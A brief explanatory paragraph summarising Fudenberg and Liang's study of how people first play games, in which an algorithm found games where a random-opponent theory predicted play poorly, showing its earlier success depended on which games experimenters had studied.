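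One simple theory of how people move the first time they play a game assumes that they expect their opponent to move at random. It predicted play in existing experiments very well, so Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to find games in which the theory would probably fail. The theory predicted people's moves in those games poorly, but the moves still followed consistent patterns that a different model explained better. The theory's earlier success had depended partly on which games experimenters had chosen to study.
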